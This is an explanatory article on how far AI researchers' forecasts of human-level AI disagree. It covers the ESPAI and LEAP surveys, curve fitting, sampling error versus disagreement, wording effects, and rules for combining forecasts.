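# How widely AI researchers' timeline forecasts differ, and what their disagreement implies

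## How researchers are asked for dates, and three things "spread" can mean

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, most often the level at which machines could do all the work that people do. Some forecasters extrapolate past progress or build explicit models, and others ask AI researchers. Surveys of AI experts go back to at least 2009. The public usually hears only one year from them, the year by which experts on average give human-level AI a 50% chance.

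A single forecast year, such as 2047, doesn't show how far the experts agree. It could come from a thousand people who all expect human-level AI around the middle of the century, or from a group in which a little under half expect it within ten years and most of the others doubt that anyone alive will see it. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to know what the researchers wrote down and how the survey team processed their answers.

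### The survey

Much of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times with almost the same questions.

| Edition | Who received an invitation | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then NIPS) and ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 |
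| 2023 | Authors at six venues (five conferences and a journal) | 2,778 |
| 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 |

The count for the latest edition comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The team selects experts by recent publication rather than reputation. It collects the names of people who published in a set of leading venues the previous year, looks for their email addresses and writes to each person individually. In the first round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors, and 21% replied. For the much larger 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 18,459 working addresses and a 15% response rate in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

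A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The 2023 team paid respondents $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views would have less reason to select themselves. It also looked up public details of several hundred people who had not replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Most of the traits the team checked had no significant link to people's answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but respondents and non-respondents could still differ in opinion in ways that public profiles don't show.

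To keep the survey short, the software gives each respondent a random subset of the questions, so each result is based on fewer people than the headline counts. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it, so skipped questions do not explain the gap.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

The survey has two ways of asking about human-level AI, and different respondents get each one.

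The first is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents were told this arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

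Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Surgery would count if machines could do it better than every surgeon and at lower cost, even if no hospital had a licence to use them. It would not count if a machine surgeon cost more than a human one. Respondents must also ignore anything for which being human is itself the qualification, such as serving on a jury.

HLMI is a high bar because it requires machines to do all tasks, and to do them better than people. The earlier survey on which the 2016 team based its wording asked only about machines that could do *most* human professions as well as a typical person.

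On a plain reading, HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but the questions are presented differently. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents give dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the team analysed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Different people answered each question, so nobody had to reconcile the two.

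These respondents are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2023 survey, 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the arrival of HLMI or something like it. Many of the others may have had to put numbers on the question for the first time when they took the survey.

### From three answers to a curve

The survey asks each respondent for three pairs, each a probability and a number of years, rather than a single year. The question takes one of two forms.

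With *fixed-probabilities* questions, respondents estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. With *fixed-years* questions, respondents estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. For other milestones, the last horizon is 50 years. The 40-year horizon is an old mistake that the team kept so that editions would stay comparable. (The paper on the 2016 edition gives the horizons as 10, 25 and 50 years.) According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents got each form, and each person kept the same form for the whole survey.

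Logically, a respondent's answers to either form should give three points on the same *cumulative curve*, which shows the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. The curve can level off but never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. About 200 respondents in 2023 gave probabilities that fell over time, and the team excluded those answers.

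Suppose a researcher, Ana, takes the survey in 2023 and gets the fixed-probabilities form. She puts a 10% chance on HLMI within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50. On a chart with years along the bottom and probability up the side, her answers are three dots, at 2028, 2043 and 2073.

Three dots are silent about 2053, so the team draws a curve through or near them. It uses the gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times, whose curve has two adjustable numbers. One sets its shape and the other stretches it along the time axis. Writing F(t) for the height of the curve t years from now, the computer looks for the pair of numbers that makes this sum as small as possible:

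(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

For Ana, the best shape is about 1.6 and the best stretch is about 15.5 years. The resulting curve passes within one percentage point of all three of her answers. It also gives probabilities she never wrote down, such as about a 69% chance of HLMI by 2053. If she had received the fixed-years form instead and been perfectly consistent, she would have answered roughly 23%, 50% and 82% for 10, 20 and 40 years. Real respondents are not this consistent, and the form of the question shifts their answers.

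Ana's answers are easy to fit, but a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three dots exactly. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of responses. His paper *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) shows that in the worst cases the curve hits two of the dots and misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which removes nearly all of that person's doubt. Respondents never saw their curves, so they couldn't correct them. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three dots, the average over all respondents hardly changed, so the flaw matters mainly to someone who wants to know what individuals think.

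A few people write "never" instead of a number of years. In 2023 the team recorded these answers as 100 million years, and it reports that the exact figure made no difference to its analysis.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error

Describing a spread takes some vocabulary. Imagine nine researchers who each say how many years it will take for HLMI to become as likely as not, and line up their answers from soonest to latest:

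5, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 50, 100, never

The *median* is the middle answer, here 20 years, with four answers on either side. A *percentile* describes an answer's position when the answers are put in order. The 25th percentile is a quarter of the way along, here 12 years, and the 75th is three quarters of the way along, here 50 years. The range between those two is the *interquartile range*, which contains the middle half of the answers. The "never" doesn't affect any of these measures, because it simply counts as the latest answer, but it makes an ordinary average of the nine impossible to calculate.

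The range from 12 to 50 years measures **disagreement**, the differences between one person's forecast and another's.

The same terms also describe a single person's curve, which causes much confusion. Ana's curve reaches 25% after about 10 years and 75% after about 34, so her own interquartile range is 10 to 34 years. That range measures her **individual uncertainty**, or how unsure she is about the date.

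Either kind of spread can exist without the other. If a thousand people all hold Ana's curve, they agree completely, but each is very unsure. In a second group of a thousand, each person is certain of one exact year, but almost everybody disagrees. Their answers follow Ana's curve, so 10% name a year within the next 5 years, half name one within the next 20, and so on. Averaging the curves in each group year by year, which is how the ESPAI team produces its published forecast, gives the same result for both groups.

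So you can't tell from the width of an average curve how much of it comes from each researcher's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between researchers. The 2023 paper has a chart with a horizontal bar for each milestone, running from the year when the average curve reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. Each bar covers the middle half of the averaged probability, which combines both kinds of spread, and not the range in which the middle half of researchers put their dates. Grace and colleagues caution that the bars show the uncertainty that participants expressed and not "estimation uncertainty".

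The third kind of spread is estimation uncertainty, or **sampling error**, which has nothing to do with AI. The team wants to know what the average author at these venues thinks, but it hears from only some of them, and a different few hundred respondents would have produced a slightly different average. Statisticians estimate how different with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample of the same size at random from the actual respondents, with repeats allowed, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the average curve for that sample, then repeats the process, 10,000 times in the 2016 analysis. The band that holds the middle 95% of those average curves is the 95% confidence interval.

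Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people who answer, so asking four times as many people cuts the uncertainty in their average forecast by about half. It doesn't reduce how much their forecasts differ from one another.

This matters for reading the survey's best-known chart, the main one in the paper on the 2023 edition. It shows the average HLMI curves for 2022 and 2023, which reach 50% in 2060 and 2047 respectively. Each average has a shaded 95% band around it, and faint curves in the background show the forecasts of some randomly chosen individuals. The 2023 band is visibly thinner than the 2022 one. Someone glancing at the chart could easily conclude that researchers had moved closer to agreement over those fourteen months, or that they nearly agreed to begin with.

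Neither conclusion follows, because the bands show only sampling error. According to the caption, the thinner band is due to a larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging". The team had 461 usable HLMI answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, about 3.7 times as many. If researchers' opinions had stayed exactly as scattered as before, the larger sample alone would have cut the band's width by nearly half. The bands also can't show whether people who ignored the invitation hold different views, because the bootstrap resamples only the answers of people who replied.

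Adamczewski worked out what the chart would look like if the shading showed disagreement instead. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves "would cover almost the entire plot". Even the middle 70% or 80% covered so much of the plot that he shaded only the middle half, the widest range he still found informative.

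## How far apart individual answers are

Respondents' raw answers, before any curve fitting or averaging, are the clearest evidence of disagreement. Adamczewski tabulated them for 2023. In the table below, the middle 70% of answers fall between the 15th and 85th percentiles.

| 2023 question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
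| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

The answers in the first row correspond to 2030, 2043 and 2073. About one respondent in seven gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2030, and about as many thought it would not reach an even chance until 2073 or later. For FAOL, the corresponding years are 2043 and 2223. The order is reversed in the bottom two rows, where a low number comes from a sceptic.

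The answers for 10% and 90% show the spread more clearly. At least 15% of respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 15 years, which is sooner than the median respondent gave it a 50% chance. At least another 15% thought the chance would take 20 years or more to reach 10%. So some researchers' answers imply a chance of 90% or more that HLMI arrives by 2043, others' imply 10% or less, and the median is 50%.

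Answers vary widely even about one familiar job, so vagueness about what "every task" covers can't fully explain the disagreement. When respondents gave the chance that machines could fully take over a retail salesperson's work by 2043, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 10% to 98%.

Respondents may not realise how far apart their forecasts are. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% chose "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot".

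All these answers date from October 2023. The title of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 edition includes the words "sooner than we thought", so the typical dates have probably moved since.

### A mean of 457,000 years

Adamczewski also calculated the means, which the table leaves out. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was 1,310 years, although the median was 20. For a 90% chance, the mean was about 457,000 years.

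A handful of people produce figures like these. With the survey team counting each "never" as 100 million years, four of them among the 875 usable fixed-probabilities answers about HLMI would give a mean of

4 × 100,000,000 / 875 ≈ 457,000 years

which matches the reported figure. The other 871 people hardly matter. All of them could double their estimates and the mean would look the same, whereas if the team had recorded "never" as a billion years, the mean would have come out ten times as large. The figure of 1,310 years at the 50% mark is too low to include any "never", since even one would push it above 114,000. One person who wrote a million years would account for most of it.

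One enormous answer can greatly raise the mean number of years, because nobody can answer less than zero years to balance it. Müller and Bostrom polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their form limited this effect by accepting no year after 5000, but the mean year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was still 2081, compared with a median of 2040. Medians and percentiles avoid the problem. Averaging probabilities instead of years also avoids it, because a probability can't go above 100%.

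### Two clusters

Adamczewski also combined all the answers, giving HLMI and FAOL equal weight and using both forms of the question. The median respondent gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, while a quarter of respondents give it less than 1% and another quarter give it more than 60%. By 2103 the median is 80%, and the middle half of answers ranges from 25% to 100%. These numbers come from fitted curves, since no question specified 2048 or 2103.

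The FAOL answers split more starkly than the HLMI answers do in any year. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' curves give for FAOL arriving by several future years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority are close to zero, with a tail of people at higher probabilities. For 2080 and 2100, there are two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, and Adamczewski describes opinion as extremely polarised. Most respondents are nearly certain that FAOL will have arrived by 2500, but a significant minority aren't.

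Answers can cluster near 0% and 100% even if researchers don't fall into two camps. Suppose that people's expected dates are spread evenly between 2050 and 2150, and that everyone feels sure of their own date to within ten years. If they are asked for the probability of arrival by 2100, the 40% with dates before 2090 will answer near 100%, the 40% with dates after 2110 will answer near 0%, and only 20% will be in between. The clusters are better evidence that many respondents' individual uncertainty is small compared with the disagreement than that there are two camps. If everyone were very uncertain about the date, most answers would be somewhere in the middle.

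Some of the split probably comes from the survey's methods. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities questions gave FAOL a 50% chance within 70 years, while the median respondent to the fixed-years questions gave it only a 10% chance within 50 years, so each question type may be producing a different cluster of answers. The gamma curves also push some answers towards the extremes, as they did with the respondent whose 90% became 99.98%.

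### Respondents who say "never"

The number of researchers who doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive depends heavily on how a survey lets them answer.

In the fixed-probabilities form of ESPAI, respondents who think the chance of HLMI will never reach a given level have to type "never" into a box meant for a number. Judging by the means, nobody did so for a 50% chance, and about four people in 875 did so for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom's form had a tick-box marked "never" for each probability. Of their 170 respondents, 1.2% ticked it for a 10% chance, 4.1% for a 50% chance and 16.5% for a 90% chance. Their milestone was also easier, because machines only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

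The tick-box may not explain all of this difference, because Müller and Bostrom polled a different mix of people. One of their four groups had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and many of its members were critical of bold claims about progress. Another had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and the other two were members of a Greek AI association and highly cited AI authors. ESPAI may also lose some doubters when its team discards incomplete answers, which would include those from anyone who left the 90% box empty because no year seemed right. In 2023 the team discarded 568 of the 17,793 answers to its milestone questions for being incomplete.

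Someone who answers "never" at the 90% mark sees more than a 10% chance that human-level AI never arrives, so their cumulative curve levels off below 90%. They may still think it more likely than not by 2040. If they thought it probably wouldn't happen at all, they would also answer "never" at the 50% mark.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. There were only 7 for a 50% chance, so leaving them out hardly affects that median. For a 90% chance there were 28. Counting those as later than any date given would move the median from the middle of the other 142 answers to about 60% of the way through them, so it would probably be later than the reported 2075.

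Many more people have expressed doubt in response to other questions. Earlier in the same questionnaire, 17.8% of respondents ticked a statement that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI. That is over four times the share who ticked "never" for a 50% chance, so both figures are unlikely to reflect settled views. Müller and Bostrom also publish votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Of 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years. That question covered all of human intelligence, not only work, so some "never" votes may have come from people who think a machine could do any job but could never have a mind like ours.

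Fixed-years questions cannot record "never". At least 15% of the people who answered them gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. Some may have expected it in the next century and others not at all, but their answers look the same. Fitting a gamma curve then rules out "never", because the curve always climbs to 100% eventually. So a researcher who sees a 30% chance that FAOL never comes ends up with a curve on which it comes late.

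### Asking whether before asking when

A survey can separate these doubts by asking first whether human-level AI will arrive and then when. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, did this in April and May 2026. It regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments).

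LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that meets a standard in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave dates, assuming this happens.

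According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's answer to the first part was 80%. For the second part, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80% for the first part, and their median year for the second was 2047.

The year 2050 is therefore a midpoint only for the cases in which AGI arrives this century. To find the overall chance by a given year, each conditional chance has to be multiplied by 0.8:

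| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Because 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the corresponding year is halfway between 2050 and 2065, which is 2057 or 2058. Counting the remaining 20% moves the date of the 50% overall chance seven or eight years later.

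This estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of separate answers. Some panelists' midpoints would move much further. For example, someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 doesn't reach even odds until the end of the century, no matter how early their dates are if it does arrive by then.

The published range from 2039 to 2065 describes the typical panelist's own uncertainty, not how much panelists disagree. In a hypothetical panel of three, the first member might put the 25% and 75% points at 2028 and 2034, the second at 2039 and 2065, and the third at 2075 and 2095. The median of the earlier years is 2039 and the median of the later years is 2065. Both medians would stay the same if the first and third panelists moved much closer to the second, or much further away. The Institute's summary gives no matching figure for how far apart panelists' midpoints are.

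LEAP's first white paper gives a general idea. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts across all questions. If they measured variation as variance, the usual statistical measure, the two parts add up like this:

total variance = average variance within a panelist's forecast + variance between panelists' central forecasts

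When the two parts are equal, panelists' central forecasts differ from one another about as much as a typical panelist expects the actual outcome to differ from their own forecast. If the AGI question resembles the average LEAP question, the middle half of panelists' central forecasts would cover a range about as wide as 2039 to 2065. This is a guess, because panelists could easily disagree more about AGI dates than about a typical question.

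Some forecasters outside the panel are far from its median. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones alone. This is a narrower milestone than AGI, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

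### How much comes from the wording

LEAP's AGI is in some ways an easier target than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and can cost more than a human worker. LEAP's respondents also answered more than two years later. Yet their median date is later than 2047, when the 2023 HLMI curve reaches 50%. The two panels are different, so the wording of the questions may not explain the gap, but ESPAI contains comparisons in which wording must explain the difference.

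In 2023, the average curve for people who received the HLMI question in fixed-probabilities form reached 50% after 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who received the fixed-years form. Grace and colleagues note that the fixed-years form has produced later forecasts in every edition they analysed.

The software assigned the two forms at random, and the groups returned 875 and 837 usable answers. In groups that large, random assignment splits optimists and pessimists almost evenly, so the two averages would have been nearly the same if the form had made no difference. The 17 extra years therefore come from the question, and the second group would have given much earlier dates if it had received the other form.

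The effect also appears in forecasts for ordinary jobs. For retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group thought the chance would reach 50% by then or sooner.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger, at about 70 years. The average curve reaches 50% after 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL, although the two milestones are defined almost identically. Respondents were again assigned to the questions at random, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

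Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, though they note that the survey presents the two questions differently. Only FAOL respondents name a job they expect to be among the last automated, and doing so could well make them think of the hardest cases. They most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by scientific ones.

Thinking about jobs seems to lead people to give later dates, even when the question covers a single occupation rather than all of them. The 2023 forecasts for automating surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the forecast for HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than people can do everything a surgeon does.

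The survey team also estimates timelines in a third way. It asks respondents how far their own area of AI has come towards human level since they joined it, then calculates how long the rest would take at the same rate. The median result in 2023 was 19 years. This is much closer to the HLMI answer than to the FAOL one, although reaching human level in one area isn't the same as reaching it in all of them.

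Readers mostly see only the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Wording still can't account for most of the spread. The answers in the first row of the opening table all respond to the same question in the same form, yet the 85th percentile is about seven times the 15th. In the FAOL row, it is ten times the 15th. The difference between the two questions' medians is smaller, with the FAOL median of 70 years 3.5 times the HLMI median of 20.

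A rough calculation can estimate how much of the spread comes from the question people were asked. It uses the logarithm of each answer, so that going from 10 years to 20 counts the same as going from 50 to 100. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the percentiles in the table imply a standard deviation of about 0.95 for HLMI and 1.1 for FAOL, with the two medians about 1.25 apart. In a group where half the people answered each question, the difference between the questions would account for about a quarter of the total variance. The other three quarters would come from differences among people who read the same words. For the two forms of the HLMI question, whose answers differ by a factor of two, the same calculation attributes only about an eighth of the variance to the form.

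Adamczewski's range of 1% to 60% by 2048 combines answers to both questions in both forms, so it is wider than it would be if everyone had answered the same question in the same form. It fairly describes the survey's answers, but it overstates how much any two researchers would disagree if they used the same definition.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

LEAP also had a problem with wording in November 2025. For one question, the panel read long descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030, after slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. LEAP's white paper originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid-progress one.

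Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that panelists had answered a different question: what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal then worked out why this matters.

There are three questions that a hurried reader could confuse: how likely rapid progress is, how likely it is that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. In titotal's example, a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will choose it by mistake. Her answer to the second question should be

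0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

so she would report 36% while believing 23%. The third question adds a further complication, because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Suppose she expects 49 members of a 57-person panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, which rewards her for giving the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances. That comes to a little over a third of the panel. A rule that used the plain size of the error would reward her for naming the likelier outcome, which is under a quarter.

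Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. Nobody can tell which of the three questions each panelist had in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the results, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". But it defended the design on the grounds that people may still argue in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes, so LEAP can score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the Institute also argued that the question is useful for someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because it makes him predict his colleagues' opinion instead of repeating his own. titotal accepted that this was one question out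 of 18 and had little effect on the report's main findings.

The Institute makes a good case for asking questions it can score, but that doesn't justify the original 23%. titotal proposed asking panelists directly how likely each scenario is, and adding a separate question about the panel's vote to use for scoring.

Bouchard's main complaint, which the correction didn't address, was that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. Panelists who expect less progress than that have no scenario to choose, and reading three ambitious scenarios may raise everyone's idea of normal progress.

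The spring 2026 question about AGI is partly similar, since panelists gave the chance that most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. Someone who is sure AGI will come, but expects colleagues to argue about the label for years, should give a lower probability or a later date than their real forecast for AGI. The 80% may therefore be slightly too low, and the 2050 slightly too late, as measures of what panelists believe.

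### Divided or unstable

If a few words can move the average forecast by decades, perhaps many respondents have no fixed forecast. Adamczewski allows in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. On this view, a researcher who answers "20 years" forms that estimate only when asked, influenced by the wording and whatever else is in mind, and might have said 50 on another day.

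The HLMI and FAOL answers fit this account well. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expect machines that do everything better than people to exist for generations before all jobs can be automated. He thought they had chosen not to think about it very hard. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment with people outside the field, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events.

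Wording can't explain the spread among people who were randomly assigned the same question, but those people may hold different views or may each be giving a somewhat arbitrary number. The spread is probably not pure noise, because noise would be unrelated to who is answering. In all three editions that Grace and colleagues analysed, people who took their first degree in Asia gave earlier dates than people who took theirs in North America. Part of the spread is therefore stable, though it could be a small part.

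Asking the same people twice would show how much of the spread is stable. Suppose a few hundred researchers answer the HLMI question in March and again in April, with no major news in between. If they hold real and different views, those who give late dates in March will mostly give late dates in April. If they are improvising, a person's second answer will be about as far from their first as from a stranger's. A correlation of 0.7 between the two sets of answers would suggest that roughly 70% of the variance reflects lasting differences between people and 30% is noise. Giving everyone the other form of the question in April would also show whether wording shifts everyone's answers by a similar amount or mainly affects people who hadn't thought about the question before.

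ESPAI's published results can't provide this test, because nobody answers more than one version of the question.

LEAP is better suited to this because it keeps the same panel and has repeated one broad question. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first forecast. Of the rest, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

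One point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so even an answer that stayed within a point could have changed substantially. The 74% is also less impressive if panelists' forecasts were close together to begin with. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, two unrelated answers would fall within a point of each other about three quarters of the time. Nine months of AI news separated the two rounds, so some of the people who moved may have changed their minds for good reasons.

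## What a median or an average does with disagreement

A survey team has to choose a rule for combining hundreds of individual curves into one published date. When answers differ this much, two sensible rules can produce quite different results from the same replies.

### Three rules for combining forecasts

The ESPAI team averages the respondents' fitted curves year by year, and 2047 is the year in which the average HLMI curve crosses 50%. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability of arrival within t years, F₂(t) the second's, and so on up to the nth, the combined curve is

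F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Statisticians call this a *linear pool*. If three respondents' curves give HLMI a 1%, 20% and 60% chance of arriving by 2040, the linear pool gives (1 + 20 + 60) / 3 = 27%.

A second rule takes the median of the probabilities for each year instead, which here is 20%.

A third rule works with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

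O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then P = O / (1 + O)

The three respondents' odds are about 0.0101, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.0038, and the cube root of that is about 0.156. Dividing 0.156 by 1.156 gives a probability of about 13%.

The rules differ most in how they respond when one person takes a more extreme view:

| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
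| 1%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| 0%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 0% |
| 1%, 20%, 99% | 40% | 20% | 39% |

The mean barely changes if one person answers 0.1% instead of 1%. The geometric mean falls by nearly half, because in odds that drop is proportionally about as large as one from 50% to 9%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who answers 0.1% has good grounds for being so sure.

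The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. If all three respondents learn something that doubles their odds, combining their new forecasts gives 24%, and so does doubling the odds of the old combined forecast. With the linear pool, averaging the new forecasts gives 37%, but doubling the odds of the old average gives 43%.

The third row of the table shows why Adamczewski couldn't use this rule on the survey. One person who is certain that HLMI won't arrive by 2040 sets the whole group's forecast to 0%, and one who is certain that it will sets the forecast to 100%. If the group includes both, the formula has no answer. Many respondents did write 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer rounds them to 0% or 100%.

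One fix is to pull extreme answers inward before combining them, which statisticians call winsorizing. If every probability below 10% counts as 10% and every probability above 90% counts as 90%, the three forecasts become 10%, 20% and 60%, and the geometric mean of odds rises from 13% to 26%, almost the same as the ordinary mean. Adamczewski found a similar match in the real data. He thought it odd to distrust answers below 10% or above 90% when half the respondents were asked about exactly those two levels. He didn't use the method for his main estimate because the choice of cut-off changes the result enormously.

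A team could also average years instead of probabilities, by finding when each person's curve reaches 50% and combining those dates. The mean fails here because a few people answer "never" or a million years. The median works, and it gives the same curve whether the team combines years or probabilities. The people who give at least 30% for 2050 are the same people whose curves reach 30% by 2050, so if the median probability for 2050 is at least 30%, the median date for reaching 30% is 2050 or earlier. This convenience is the only reason Adamczewski states for choosing the median, and he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

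### From 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski's preferred curve for 2023 both switches to the median and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving each question equal weight.

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For FAOL, Grace and colleagues report 2116 as the 50% year. The 2110 comes from Adamczewski's recalculation.)

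Nearly all of the 26-year shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the HLMI and FAOL questions, rather than from using medians. When Adamczewski keeps the two questions separate, his method gives 50% years very similar to the survey team's.

The switch to the median appears to move the 20% and 80% years more than the 50% year. The published points allow a rough estimate of what merging alone would have done, because averaging the two sets of answers with equal weight gives a curve halfway between the two published ones. In 2037 the FAOL curve is at 10% and the HLMI curve is at about 30%, so the halfway curve is at about 20%. Merging therefore moves the 20% year from 2031 to about 2037, and the median moves it another 11 years, to 2048. The halfway curve crosses 50% in the 2070s, close to Adamczewski's 2073. In 2110 HLMI is at 80% and FAOL is at 50%, so the halfway curve is only at about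 65%. It reaches 80% some time after that, perhaps long after, whereas the median curve reaches 80% in 2103.

So using the median instead of the mean leaves the middle of the forecast roughly the same and brings the two ends closer to it. Adamczewski saw the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four jobs in the survey. In the early years, most people give low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which raises the mean but not the median. In the late years, most people are nearly certain, and a minority of doubters lowers the mean.

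He argues that the questions should be merged because HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, and because readers will remember only one date whatever the survey team publishes. If the team offers two, people can pick the one that suits them. He adds that the team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers without publishing separate curves, so an objection to merging would also apply to the official figures.

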